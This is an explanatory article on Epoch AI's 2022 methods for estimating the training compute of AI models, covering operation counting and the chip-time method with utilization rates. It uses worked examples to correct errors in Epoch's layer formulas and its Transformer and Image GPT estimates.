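# Epoch's 2022 method for estimating AI training compute, and how it has held up

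## What the 2022 report measures and why outsiders have to estimate it

Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that chips perform to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model, measures the size of a training run. Developers often leave the figure out of their papers, so outsiders have to estimate it from what the developers did disclose. In January 2022, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, who founded the research organisation Epoch AI a few months later, described two ways to do this in *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models*. Operation counting derives the total from a model's architecture and the amount of data it processed. The chip-time method multiplies training time by the number of chips, their peak speed and the utilization rate, which is the share of that speed the run achieved. Epoch AI still uses both methods for its public database of AI models.

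### Operations, speeds and passes

The unit is the FLOP, or floating point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of numbers in the format computers use for fractions. Most of the work in a neural network consists of multiplying an input by a weight (one of the adjustable numbers that training sets) and adding the product to a running total, which takes two FLOP. Chips usually perform the pair as one instruction, a fused multiply-add, so some software counts it as one operation. Sevilla and colleagues count two, because the chip maker NVIDIA appears to count two when it states the peak speed of its chips. Mixing the two conventions causes an error of a factor of two. Specialists make this mistake too. In *The "Ideal" PyTorch FLOP Counter (with __torch_dispatch__)*, a thread on the developer forum for the machine learning library PyTorch, a user pointed out that the counter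 tallied multiply-adds and that its results needed doubling.

A FLOP is a unit of work, while FLOP/s, operations per second, is a unit of speed. Older papers often use a third unit, the petaflop/s-day, which is the work a machine does in one day at 10^15 FLOP/s. In a footnote that AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* reproduces, OpenAI compared it to the kilowatt-hour, which also multiplies a rate by a time. A day has 86,400 seconds, so a petaflop/s-day is exactly 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, the definition that *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) uses for its own models. Sevilla and colleagues round it to 10^20. This overstates the unit by 16%, which is small beside the other uncertainties but can confuse readers who convert published figures between units.

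None of these units accounts for numerical precision. An operation on 16-bit numbers counts the same as one on 32-bit numbers, even though chips do 16-bit operations much faster. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the current documentation for the database, also applies no multiplier for the number format.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the forward pass, the model computes an output from an input, such as a prediction of the next token. In the backward pass, the software computes how each weight should change to reduce the error. The backward pass takes roughly twice as many operations as the forward pass, so a full pass takes about three times as many as a forward pass alone. Developers group the training examples into batches and usually update the weights once per batch. An epoch is one run through the whole dataset. Sevilla and colleagues give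 a hypothetical example of a training run with 10 epochs, each with 100 batches of 128 sequences, which makes 128,000 full passes.

### Why researchers want the number, and why papers lack it

The argument for tracking training compute goes back to *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a May 2018 OpenAI post by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez that later writers cite as "AI and Compute". Amodei and Hernandez named three drivers of progress in AI: better algorithms, more data and more compute. They argued that only compute is easy to quantify. They focused on the amount used to train one model, which they thought was more likely than the speed of a single chip or the capacity of the largest data centre to track how powerful the best models are.

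Researchers can use training compute figures to study whether a new model is better because of a new idea or because its developer used more compute. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu used a dataset of compute estimates in this way to study progress in image classifiers. Forecasters can use the figures to draw trends, and legislators can use them to decide which models should carry legal duties, since the figures are available before anyone has tested the model. *Please Report Your Compute*, an opinion piece that Epoch published in *Communications of the ACM* soon after the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, makes these arguments. It gives figures of about 7 × 10^5 FLOP for the Perceptron, a neural network from 1958, and up to 3 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, which was Epoch's estimate at the time.

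The same piece reports a small survey in which none of the papers that won awards or honourable mentions at three leading conferences in 2021 (ICLR, AAAI and NeurIPS) stated its compute unambiguously. NeurIPS encouraged authors to report the compute they had used, but generally accepted a description of the hardware and training setup. Such a description helps with estimation, but many papers lack even that. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) reports that papers often omitted the hardware or the training time, and that Epoch's researchers often had to guess the chip from the year of publication when a paper's authors could not supply an answer.

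Training compute goes unreported partly because the field has no norm of reporting FLOP and no reliable tool that prints the number at the end of a run, and partly because of secrecy. OpenAI checked most of its 2018 figures with the researchers concerned and noted that a few could not reveal the missing details publicly. A commenter on the 2022 report said that teams building the largest and most worrying models had not been forthcoming about compute.

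### From "AI and Compute" to Epoch

Both estimation methods appear in the appendix to OpenAI's post. OpenAI counted operations directly when a paper gave enough detail, and otherwise estimated compute from chip time and an assumed utilization rate, usually 33%. It aimed to be right within a factor of two or three.

OpenAI applied both methods to AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. Operation counting starts from 1.2 million images, 90 epochs and 0.75 billion multiply-and-adds per image, then multiplies by two for the FLOP convention and by three for the forward and backward passes. OpenAI gives the result as 0.0054 petaflop/s-days (the product is closer to 0.0056). The chip-time method uses the AlexNet paper's report of two graphics cards running for five to six days. Two cards at 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s each, for 5.5 days at 33% utilization, give 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. The post has five worked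 examples with a figure from each method, and the widest gap is a factor of 1.4, for Neural Architecture Search. This agreement suggests that the methods are consistent, but it does not test either against a measured total, and the utilization rate was in each case an assumption drawn from experience.

Sevilla and colleagues say their report is largely based on "AI and Compute" and explains that work's methods in more detail. They added a table of operation counts for common types of network layer, a table of typical chip speeds by year for papers that don't name their hardware, and advice on picking a utilization rate.

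The summary that Sevilla and colleagues posted on two sister discussion forums, the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, is dated 20 January 2022 and lists five names: Jaime Sevilla, Lennart Heim, Marius Hobbhahn, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho. The full document adds a sixth, Pablo Villalobos. None of them worked for Epoch then, as Epoch dates its founding to April 2022. When the same six published a paper in February 2022, they gave as affiliations five universities and the Centre for the Governance of AI, and they had been calling their joint work "Parameter, Compute and Data Trends in Machine Learning". Epoch AI's *Announcing Epoch*, published that June, lists a founding team of seven that includes all six. The organisation later put the report on its website, so "Epoch's 2022 method" is a fair name, although the report predates Epoch.

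### What goes into the total

Researchers usually try out several versions of a model, discard most of them, and train the one they like on a large general dataset (pretraining). They may then train it further on a smaller, specialised one (fine-tuning). Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* recommends, in an appendix to the web version, counting pretraining and leaving out the trial runs, because someone who wants to reproduce the model needs only the final recipe and because papers seldom report how much compute the trials used. The second reason is a matter of convenience. *Please Report Your Compute* concedes that also reporting the earlier experiments would be "a more rigorous approach", but settles for the final run as the main figure.

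The choice can change the estimate greatly. In the Neural Architecture Search project, software trained 12,800 candidate networks to find a good design. OpenAI counted them all and arrived at 22 petaflop/s-days, while a single candidate took about 0.0017. Sevilla and colleagues write about researchers who tweak models by hand, so their rule does not clearly settle a case where the search is itself the invention. For ordinary models, training compute measures only what it took to train the finished model, which can be far less than the developer used to find out how to build it.

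Epoch has since refined the rule slightly. The database's training compute figure includes pretraining and the compute used to train any existing model the developer built on. Epoch now records fine-tuning in a separate column.

Epoch recommends counting operations wherever the inputs are known, because the other method depends on utilization, which is hard for outsiders to determine. Ideally, an estimator uses both methods and compares the results.

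### Why the authors did not rely on profilers

A computer could count training compute, rather than leaving people to estimate it, by running a profiler, a program that logs what another program does as it runs, including, in principle, every floating point operation. In 2021, Marius Hobbhahn tested several profilers on 13 image classification networks, all on one type of NVIDIA chip.

For the forward pass, four different tools produced nearly the same counts once Hobbhahn had allowed for the multiply-and-add convention. Most of the tools did not measure the backward pass. The one setup that did, built on NVIDIA's Nsight Systems, recorded zero FLOP for some operations and counted others repeatedly, including one operation that it counted 16 times in a network called VGG13. In some networks, its count per image also changed with batch size, although it should not depend on batch size. Hobbhahn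 deleted the duplicates by hand but could not restore the missing operations. After the deletions, the count for the backward pass was close to twice that for the forward pass in most networks, as theory predicts.

When a LessWrong reader suggested checking the two methods against models whose exact compute Sevilla and colleagues could find out, they replied that they had thought of this too, but that profilers were "surprisingly buggy". That complaint may well be out of date. Hobbhahn warned that the profiler experiments were a beginner's and might contain mistakes, and later reported not having retested the tools, which other people had meanwhile tried to improve.

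Their other objection applies however good the software is. A profiler has to run while the model trains, so it can't help someone reading a paper about a model that a company has already trained on its own chips. Sevilla and colleagues wrote their guide for that situation.

### The first application: how fast training compute grows

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) used the methods in February 2022, soon after the report. It collected training compute figures for 123 milestone systems going back to 1952, using the figure in each system's own paper where there was one and estimating it otherwise. The compute used to train such systems doubled roughly every 20 months until about 2010, and about every six months after that.

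This was much slower than the 3.4-month doubling time that OpenAI had found from 15 systems between 2012 and 2018. The estimation methods were the same, and most of the gap comes from the different periods covered. When Sevilla and colleagues restricted their own data to the years from AlexNet to AlphaZero, a game-playing system of December 2017, they got 3.7 months. One possible explanation was that growth had slowed after 2017. They preferred another, which was that a few very expensive corporate projects had begun using much more compute than other systems around 2015, starting with the Go program AlphaGo. OpenAI had fitted a single trend line to both groups, which would have made it too steep. Sevilla and colleagues said they were not confident in this division.

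Rough estimates are good enough to measure a trend of this kind. With a doubling time of six months, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two misplaces a model by half a year on a chart that covers seventy years. Epoch allowed for errors of that size by multiplying each figure by a random number between one half and two and refitting the line, a thousand times over. However, Epoch says in a footnote to its summary of the paper that it often assumed a utilization rate of 10%, whereas in its January report it recommends 30% or 40%. If Epoch applied the lower rate evenly across the years, this would lower the whole curve without changing its slope, but individual entries could be too low by a factor of three or four.

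The growth rate has held up since. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* repeated the analysis with three times as many estimates and found that training compute for notable models grew 4.1 times a year from 2010 to May 2024, with a 90% interval of 3.7 to 4.6. Epoch recommended "4-5x/year" as the summary figure, or a doubling every five to six months. OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time would mean more than tenfold growth a year. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard put growth for frontier language models at five times a year.

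## Counting operations from the architecture

An estimator who knows a model's architecture and the size of its training data can calculate training compute without knowing anything about the chips. The calculation starts with one forward pass. Every connection between two neurons, the units that add up weighted inputs, requires one multiply-and-add, or 2 FLOP. A fully connected layer in which each of 1,024 neurons feeds each of 4,096 others has about 4.2 million connections and takes about 8.4 million FLOP per input. Estimators ignore the roughly 8,000 further FLOP, 0.1% of the work, needed to add a constant to each result and apply a nonlinear function.

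Including the backward pass triples the count, and the network makes one full pass per training example per epoch. This gives the formula in the 2022 report:

training compute = 2 × connections × 3 × examples × epochs

Nearly all current language models are transformers, an architecture in which almost every weight multiplies exactly one number per token. The number of connections a token passes through is therefore about the same as the number of parameters (the weights and other values that training adjusts), and the formula becomes:

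training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Here a token counts once for each time the model trains on it. Epoch AI's documentation treats the two formulas as equivalent for transformers.

The number of parameters in a model can differ widely from the number of connections. A convolutional network, a common design for processing images, applies the same few weights at thousands of positions, so it has far more connections than parameters. A word embedding, a table in which the model looks up a list of numbers for each token, can have many millions of parameters but needs no arithmetic. When the two counts differ, the number of connections is the one to use.

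### Why the backward pass costs twice as much

Marius Hobbhahn and Jaime Sevilla (2021), in *What's the backward-forward FLOP ratio for Neural Networks?*, derived the factor of two from the equations of training. In the forward pass, a layer multiplies its inputs by its weight matrix. The backward pass through that layer starts with how the error depends on the layer's outputs. It then calculates how the error depends on each weight, which is needed to update the weights, and how the error depends on the layer's inputs, which is needed to continue to the layer below. Each of these two calculations takes a matrix multiplication of the same size as the one in the forward pass, so the backward-forward ratio is 2:1.

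The first layer has no layer below it, so the software can skip the second multiplication there, making that layer's ratio 1:1. Updating the weights also takes operations, which can raise the ratio above 2:1. With the simplest training rule, the software multiplies each weight's gradient by a step size and adds the result to the weight, which takes 2 FLOP per weight. A forward pass on one example through a fully connected layer also takes 2 FLOP per weight, so updating the weights after every example raises the ratio to 3:1.

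The update takes negligible compute when batches are large. Hobbhahn and Sevilla estimate that Adam, a more elaborate and very common update rule, takes about 18 FLOP per parameter. With 25,000 tokens in a batch, the forward and backward passes take 150,000 FLOP per parameter, so Adam adds about 0.01%. The first-layer exception also hardly affects language models. Their first layer is the embedding table, which needs training too, so the backward pass has to continue all the way down to it.

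Hobbhahn checked these predictions with a profiler on small networks built to show the extremes. One network had nearly all its weights in the first layer, and its ratio approached 1:1 as the batch size grew. Another had a single input neuron and much larger layers above it, and its ratio fell from close to 3:1 with small batches towards 2:1 with large ones. The derivation is simple enough to accept without the experiment, and the results match it, but they are weaker evidence than they look because they rely on hand-corrected profiler counts, as Hobbhahn's earlier tests did.

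The 2022 report is inconsistent about the ratio of backward-pass to forward-pass compute. Its main text uses 2:1, so it multiplies the forward pass by 3. An appendix on dropout, a technique that randomly switches off neurons during training, assumes 5 FLOP per parameter in the backward pass, which gives a ratio of 2.5, and so an appendix on recurrent networks multiplies by 3.5. The appendix figures are probably left over from an earlier draft, and they are still in Epoch AI's web version of the report. Following the appendices would make an estimate 17% too high.

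### The layer table and the convolutional example

To count a network's connections, an estimator adds up its layers. The 2022 report supplies a table of formulas for this purpose, and two of its entries have contained errors. The correct forward-pass counts for the main layer types are:

| Layer | Forward-pass FLOP | Errors in Epoch's versions |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, N inputs and M outputs | 2 × N × M | None |
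| Convolution, D filters of size K × K × C on an H × W × C input, stride S | 2 × K² × C × H × W × D / S² | Draft and current documentation have H² × W² in place of K² × H × W |
| Transposed convolution, same symbols | 2 × K² × C × H × W × D | All versions have an extra factor of C |
| LSTM (a recurrent layer), N inputs and M outputs, per step | 8 × (N + M) × M | None |
| Word embedding | 0 | None |

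A convolution slides a small filter across an image, moving it a set number of pixels at a time (the stride), and computes one weighted sum at each position. The number of operations in each sum depends on the size of the filter, K × K × C, where K is the filter's width in pixels and C is the number of channels (three for a colour photograph). The formula in Epoch AI's archived draft uses the size of the whole image instead of the size of the filter, as if every filter covered the entire image at every position. The web version of the report now has the correct formula, which agrees with the count in *Estimate theoritical FLOPs of backward pass of a DNN*, a thread on the PyTorch developer forum. As of May 2026, Epoch's documentation for its database still had the incorrect one.

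The worked example that accompanies the table still uses the old formula too, even on the page where Epoch has corrected the table. It describes a network that reads sequences of 20 images, each 400 × 400 pixels with 5 channels. A convolutional layer with 16 filters of size 5 × 5 × 5 and a stride of 2 processes each image, and an LSTM with 256 outputs then combines the images of a sequence. The report calculates the cost of the convolution as:

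2 × 400⁴ × 5 × 16 / 2² = 1.024 × 10^12 FLOP per image

The corrected formula gives:

2 × 5² × 5 × 400 × 400 × 16 / 2² = 1.6 × 10^8 FLOP per image

This is 6,400 times less, and a direct count confirms it. The layer produces 200 × 200 × 16 = 640,000 numbers, and each is a sum of 125 products, which takes 250 FLOP, for a total of 160 million FLOP.

After the correction, the LSTM accounts for most of the compute. It receives the 640,000 numbers and takes 8 × 640,256 × 256, or about 1.3 × 10^9 FLOP per image, which is about eight times as much as the convolution. The report left the LSTM out of its total because this figure was tiny beside 10^12. Together the two layers take 1.47 × 10^9 FLOP per image. The training run makes 128,000 full passes, each over a sequence of 20 images, so the network processes 2.56 million images. Multiplying by three for the forward and backward passes gives about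 1.1 × 10^16 FLOP, so the published total of 7.9 × 10^18 is about 700 times too high.

The example network is hypothetical, so the mistake did not result in a wrong published figure for a real model. But someone who applied the old formula to a real image classifier would make an error of similar size, and would probably notice it only by comparing the result with an estimate from chip time.

Epoch's table has a less noticed error in its entry for transposed convolutions, which image generators use to turn small grids of numbers into larger ones. Each of the H × W × C input numbers is multiplied by K × K weights in each of D filters, so the layer takes 2 × K² × C × H × W × D FLOP. The table multiplies by C a second time, both in the report and in the documentation, so its result for a layer with 64 input channels is 64 times too high.

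### The Transformer example

The report's other worked example is a real model, the transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for translation. The larger version of the model represents each token as a list of 1,024 numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Fully connected layers process each token separately, while attention layers let each token draw on information from the others. Each attention layer has 16 heads that work in parallel. Each head converts a token's 1,024 numbers into three lists of 64. It uses two of the lists to compare tokens, and the comparison determines how it mixes the third lists from different tokens.

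For an attention layer with h heads, the report gives the forward cost per token as:

2 × h × (W × (2D + N) + L × (D + N) + N × M)

W is the size of the input, D and N are the sizes of the short lists, L is the length of the sequence and M is the size of the output. The formula is right, but the example sets W to 64, the size of a head's short lists. Each head receives an input of 1,024 numbers, so W should be 1,024. The example uses an L of 20 and gives a cost of 2.6 × 10^6 FLOP per token, but the correct cost is 8.5 × 10^6.

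The rest of the calculation is sound. The model has six pairs of encoder and decoder layers (the encoder reads the source sentence and the decoder writes the translation). Each pair contains three attention layers and two fully connected blocks that take 1.7 × 10^7 FLOP each. A final layer that scores every word in the vocabulary adds 6.1 × 10^7:

6 × (3 × 8.5 × 10^6 + 2 × 1.7 × 10^7) + 6.1 × 10^7 ≈ 4.15 × 10^8 FLOP per token

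Vaswani and colleagues trained this model for 300,000 steps, with about 25,000 source tokens and 25,000 target tokens in each batch. The encoder processes the source tokens and the decoder the target tokens, so the right multiplier for the whole stack's operation count is 25,000. The total is 4.15 × 10^8 × 3 × 25,000 × 300,000, or about 9.3 × 10^18 FLOP. The report gives 6.97 × 10^18, which is 25% too low.

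The shortcut for language models supports the corrected figure. Vaswani and colleagues report 213 million parameters, and 6 × 213 million × 7.5 billion tokens is 9.6 × 10^18. Most of the remaining gap comes from the vocabulary, which the example takes to be 30,000 tokens when the paper gives about 37,000 for English to German. (Vaswani and colleagues' own figure is 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP, but they calculated it from chip time.)

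A parameter count in Epoch's documentation seems to support the wrong version, but only because two mistakes nearly cancel. Using the same input size of 64, Epoch gets about 2.1 × 10^8 parameters and notes that this matches the paper. The wrong input size leaves out about 53 million attention parameters. Epoch also counts three separate tables of 30,000 × 1,024 numbers, two for embeddings and one for the final layer, although the model uses a single shared table for all three. This overcounts the parameters by about 54 million.

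### Mixture-of-experts models

The shortcut assumes that a model uses every parameter to process every token, which is no longer true of many large models. In a mixture-of-experts model, most layers contain many parallel subnetworks, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. Only the active parameters, the ones that process a given token, belong in the formula.

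In January 2022, commenters on Epoch AI's forum post raised the problem of mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their experts for each input. One warned that the method would systematically overestimate the compute in these models' forward pass, and Sevilla and colleagues agreed that this caveat was worth looking into. The report did discuss dropout, which seems similar because it randomly removes parts of the network. But software usually implements dropout by multiplying a neuron's output by zero, so the chip still does the computation and the count stays the same, whereas the computation for inactive experts is skipped. Epoch now tells estimators in its documentation to count only the connections in active experts.

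The difference can exceed a factor of thirty. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, gives all the necessary inputs. The model has 1.04 trillion parameters in total. Each token passes through 8 of the 384 experts in a layer, plus one that is always on, which leaves 32.6 billion active parameters. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens:

6 × 32.6 × 10^9 × 15.5 × 10^12 ≈ 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP

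Counting all the parameters, rather than only the active ones, would give 9.7 × 10^25 FLOP, or 32 times as much. Moonshot's researchers also treat FLOP as constant when the number of active parameters is constant. In their experiments, adding more experts improved the model without adding compute. A total parameter count of a trillion is therefore a poor guide to a model's training compute.

The estimate for Kimi K2 has some small uncertainties. The technical report doesn't make clear whether the 15.5 trillion training tokens include the 460 billion used in a late stage of training. If they don't, the estimate rises by 3%. Moonshot also saved memory by discarding some intermediate results and recomputing them during the backward pass. Operation counting excludes this repeated work because it measures what the training procedure requires, not everything the chips did. Repeating the entire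 forward pass would add a third to the operations performed, but Moonshot repeated only parts of it.

For mixture-of-experts models, *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of the emissions from training AI models, also uses active parameters but then multiplies by 1.5 to cover routing and other overheads. That may be reasonable for estimating energy, since moving data between experts takes time and power, but it seems too much for counting arithmetic. In Kimi K2, a simple router that scores 384 experts from 7,168 numbers per token needs about 2.8 million weights per layer. Across the whole model, these router weights make up 0.5% of the active parameters.

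### Long contexts

Attention also involves operations that aren't reflected in the parameter count. When a head compares a token with the others in the sequence, it multiplies lists of numbers it has just computed, without using stored weights. This is the L × (D + N) term in the attention formula. In the Transformer example, with sequences of 20 tokens, it accounts for 1% of the operations in an attention layer. But the term grows in proportion to the length of the sequence, while the number of other operations per token stays the same.

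An encoder layer from the original Transformer that represents each token with d values has about 12 × d² weights, which take 24 × d² FLOP per token. Attention's comparisons between tokens take another 4 × L × d FLOP per token, where L is the sequence length. The two are equal when L is six times d, or about 6,100 tokens for d = 1,024. The multiple differs for other designs, but wider models can generally handle longer sequences before attention dominates, as *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026) also finds. Studies that need more precision count attention separately. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), on the efficiency of mixture-of-experts models, adds a term that grows with the square of the sequence length, since each of the L tokens can attend to L tokens.

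The omission is modest at the sequence lengths developers use for most of pretraining. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), which describes NVIDIA's training software, puts attention at 10% to 15% of all FLOP for short sequences and 69% at 64,000 tokens. The shortcut would therefore miss more than two thirds of the compute for a model trained entirely on 64,000-token sequences.

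Kimi K2 is nearer the lower end. Moonshot's researchers calculated that doubling the number of attention heads would increase the computation needed to run the model by 83% at a context of 128,000 tokens. This implies that the existing heads account for about 83% of the total at that length, or nearly five times everything else. Moonshot did almost all of the pretraining on sequences of 4,096 tokens, about a thirtieth as long, where the same work would add roughly 15% to the count from parameters, raising the estimate from 3.0 × 10^24 to about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The true addition may be only half as large, since a language model compares each token only with earlier ones and efficient software skips the other comparisons. The stage with longer sequences, 60 billion tokens at a length of 32,000, is too short to change the total much. Reinforcement learning on long transcripts could require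 a larger correction.

In newer designs, compute depends less on context length. The model card for *Kimi K3*, Moonshot's 2026 successor to Kimi K2, lists 93 layers, of which 69 use a form of attention whose compute per token does not grow with context length. Epoch's attention formula does not apply to those layers. The card also lists 104 billion active parameters, or about 6.2 × 10^11 FLOP per training token, but it omits the number of training tokens, so operation counting cannot give the total training compute.

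## Multiplying chip time by chip speed and utilization

When a developer leaves out the size of its model or dataset but describes its hardware, an estimator can work from the hardware instead. The formula in the 2022 report is:

training compute = training time × number of chips × peak FLOP/s × utilization rate

Developers often report the first two factors together, as chip-days or chip-hours. Four chips running for five days make 20 chip-days. The estimator then finds out which chip and number format the developer used, and looks up the matching peak speed in the manufacturer's data sheet. The estimator multiplies the chip time by this speed and by a utilization rate, which accounts for training runs falling well short of the peak. Papers often omit the number format and the utilization rate, so these cause most of the error.

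### Number formats and peak speed

The number format is the precision at which a chip stores and multiplies numbers. FP32 uses 32 bits per number, FP16 and BF16 use 16, and FP8 uses 8. Chips calculate faster with fewer bits, especially if they have tensor cores, which are circuits built for multiplying matrices. For the V100, a chip that many developers used around 2020, the NVIDIA (2019) data sheet lists 15.7 × 10^12 FLOP/s in FP32 and 125 × 10^12 on the tensor cores, which work in FP16. The choice of format changes the result by a factor of eight, while the speeds of the three versions of the chip on the sheet differ by less than 20%.

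If a paper doesn't name the number format, Epoch AI recommends assuming FP32 for work from before 2019 and a 16-bit format for big models from companies, which have engineers to optimize their training runs. Most of the PhD students Epoch asked had not tried to optimize theirs. For papers that don't name the chip either, the report gives a table of typical speeds by year, based on 35 publications. The table's 16-bit speed for 2019, 4.2 × 10^14 FLOP/s, looks wrong for a single chip. It is more than three times the V100's peak and probably comes from a Google board that holds four chips.

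Data sheets can mislead too. NVIDIA often advertises a speed for sparse matrices, in which half the entries are zero and the chip skips them. This speed is twice the ordinary (dense) one, and training rarely benefits from it. For example, NVIDIA gives a sparse 16-bit speed of 360 × 10^15 FLOP/s for a rack of 72 GB200 chips. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, a 2026 paper on training with 4-bit numbers, divides this by 72 and then by two to get a usable peak of 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s per chip.

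### The Image GPT example

The 2022 report illustrates the method with Image GPT, a 2020 model that generates images pixel by pixel. According to OpenAI's *Image GPT*, the post that announced it, the version called iGPT-L took roughly 2,500 V100-days to train. Epoch AI found no mention of the number format, assumed FP16 because a large company had trained the model, and chose a utilization rate of 30% because tensor cores rarely reach their full speed:

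2,500 days × 86,400 s × 125 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

The format is in the paper, however. In an appendix, Chen, Radford and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Pretraining from Pixels*, report that FP32 gave slightly better results than FP16 on their smallest model and that they used it for all the others. With the FP32 peak, the estimate is an eighth as large:

2,500 days × 86,400 s × 15.7 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.3 = 1.0 × 10^21 FLOP

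The paper also contains everything needed for an operation count. iGPT-L has 1.362 billion parameters, and Chen and colleagues trained it for a million steps on batches of 128 images. An image of 32 × 32 pixels makes 1,024 tokens:

6 × 1.362 × 10^9 × 10^6 × 128 × 1,024 = 1.07 × 10^21 FLOP

The two results are within about 5% of each other, but this may be luck. Chen and colleagues also trained iGPT-L on images of 48 × 48 pixels, for which the count is 2.4 × 10^21, and OpenAI does not specify which run took 2,500 V100-days. It describes the model as performing similarly to a rival called MoCo, a description that fits the 48 × 48 version better. Training that version in 2,500 V100-days would have required 71% of the FP32 peak, which is implausibly high for a model spread over many chips. Perhaps the tensor cores did part of the work, or OpenAI converted the figure from time on other hardware,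 since the paper mentions 1,024 cores of Google's TPU chips. Either way, the published estimate is between three and eight times too high. Epoch AI still uses the example, with the FP16 assumption, in its current documentation.

For some models, outsiders can't determine which number format was used in training. MedBERT's developers, for example, reported training their medical language model for a week on one V100 but didn't report the precision. Epoch AI puts the resulting uncertainty in training compute at a factor of four.

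### Why chips run below their peak

A chip reaches its peak speed only if it always has numbers ready to multiply. In practice it often waits for data from memory or from other chips, and memory speed has not grown as fast as arithmetic speed. Some layer and batch sizes also leave parts of the chip idle. These problems are worse for large models because they have to be split across many chips.

A chip may be unable to reach its advertised peak speed. In tests for *LLMQ* (2025), a training program for consumer hardware, NVIDIA's L40S achieved about 270 × 10^12 FLOP/s on one very large matrix multiplication, three quarters of its rated 362 × 10^12. Two consumer cards slightly exceeded their ratings in the same test.

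Chips also spend time on work that does not end up in the model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this in unusual detail. Beam is a mixture-of-experts model that the American company Reflection released in November 2026, after pretraining it on 6,144 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips for 21.9 days. At full pace, the run achieved 21% of the chips' 16-bit peak. But it recovered from interruptions 103 times, and after a typical restart it needed another 34 minutes to reach 90% of its normal speed. These slow periods lowered the average to 18%. Only 77% of the 21.9 days went into training steps that Reflection kept. The rest went to restarts, work lost when the run returned to an earlier checkpoint, and 1.7 days when Reflection used the cluster for something else. Over the whole period, the run therefore achieved about 14% of the peak.

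Estimating compute from total chip-days requires the average utilization over the whole period, but developers usually report utilization only for the time when training was running. Applying the reported rate to the whole period makes the estimate too high.

### What the recommended rates were based on

The 2022 report recommends a utilization rate of 30% for language models and 40% for other networks. Its authors said they were uncertain about the best rate, and the evidence they cited was mixed:

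| Evidence | Utilization rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The authors' tests of convolutional networks on single chips | 30–75% | Measured |
| OpenAI's "AI and Compute" | 33% | Assumed |
| GPT-3 and GShard, two large language models | 25% and 39% | Reported by Google researchers |
| Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's training software | 43–52% | Measured in a project to maximize utilization |
| LaMDA, a Google language model | 56.5% | Reported by the developer |
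| Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, for language models on A100 chips | About 40% | Expert's suggestion |
| A draft report on AI timelines | 10% without much optimization, 25% with it | Subjective estimate |

The 30% figure was therefore a cautious choice from the lower part of the range. Epoch AI now gives 30% to 50% as typical of large distributed runs. The reported utilization for Meta's Llama 3.1 on H100 chips, 38% to 43%, falls within this range. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) uses those figures as its reference for converting FLOP into chip-hours.

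Some newer runs, including Beam and the open model EngGPT2, fall below the range. EngGPT2's developers used the chip-time method to calculate its training compute. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports 235,000 A100 chip-hours of pretraining, with a peak speed of 312 × 10^12 FLOP/s per chip and utilization that averaged 21% and reached at most 31%. This comes to 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP. An outsider who assumed 30% utilization would get 7.9 × 10^22, which is 43% too high, and one who assumed 50% would get more than twice the right figure. The reported compute and chip-hours for post-training imply a utilization of only 8%.

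### Necessary and repeated operations

Developers measure utilization in two ways. Model FLOPs utilization counts only the operations that training requires, while hardware FLOPs utilization also counts repeated operations. The difference matters when developers repeat part of the forward pass to save memory, as Moonshot did for Kimi K2. Google's 2022 paper on its language model PaLM distinguished the two measures, with model FLOPs utilization at 46.2% and hardware FLOPs utilization at 57.8%.

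Only the first measure matches operation counting. If a developer repeats the whole forward pass, the second measure gives an estimate a third too high. This affects the evidence for the 2022 recommendation of 30%. NVIDIA's team counted a repeated forward pass in its Megatron-LM figures of 43% to 52%. Without it, the figures are 32% to 39%, much closer to the recommendation.

*Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) defines model FLOPs utilization as:

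utilization rate = tokens per second × FLOP per token / peak FLOP/s

Even with this definition, developers count different operations. Reflection leaves out attention's comparisons between tokens, which made up about 2% of the operations in Beam's pretraining. The paper on 4-bit training includes them, and they make up 22% of the total for its test model, which has sequences of 8,192 tokens. Reflection also reports 7.7% utilization for a later stage of training on contexts of 512,000 tokens. At that length the uncounted comparisons can take much of the compute, so the chips' actual utilization was probably higher.

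The peak speed in the formula varies as well, and a published utilization rate works only with the peak speed that the developer used to calculate it. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* reports utilization for 4-bit training as a share of the chip's 16-bit peak, which makes runs in different formats easy to compare. Multiplying that rate by the much higher 4-bit peak would overestimate the compute.

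### Comparing the two methods

In an appendix to the 2022 report, Epoch AI applied both methods to a few models and found that the results differed by at most a factor of 1.7. The table below repeats the test on five models whose developers published enough information to use both methods. The last column shows the operation count divided by the number of operations the chips could have done at full speed throughout training.

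| Model | Operation count (FLOP) | Chip time at 30% (FLOP) | Implied utilization rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, larger version (2017) | 9.3 × 10^18 | 6.9 × 10^18 | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024), 16-bit peak | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 35% |
| Apertus 70B (2025) | 6.3 × 10^24 | 6.4 × 10^24 | 29% |
| Beam (2026), pretraining | 3.3 × 10^24 | 7.8 × 10^24 | 13% |

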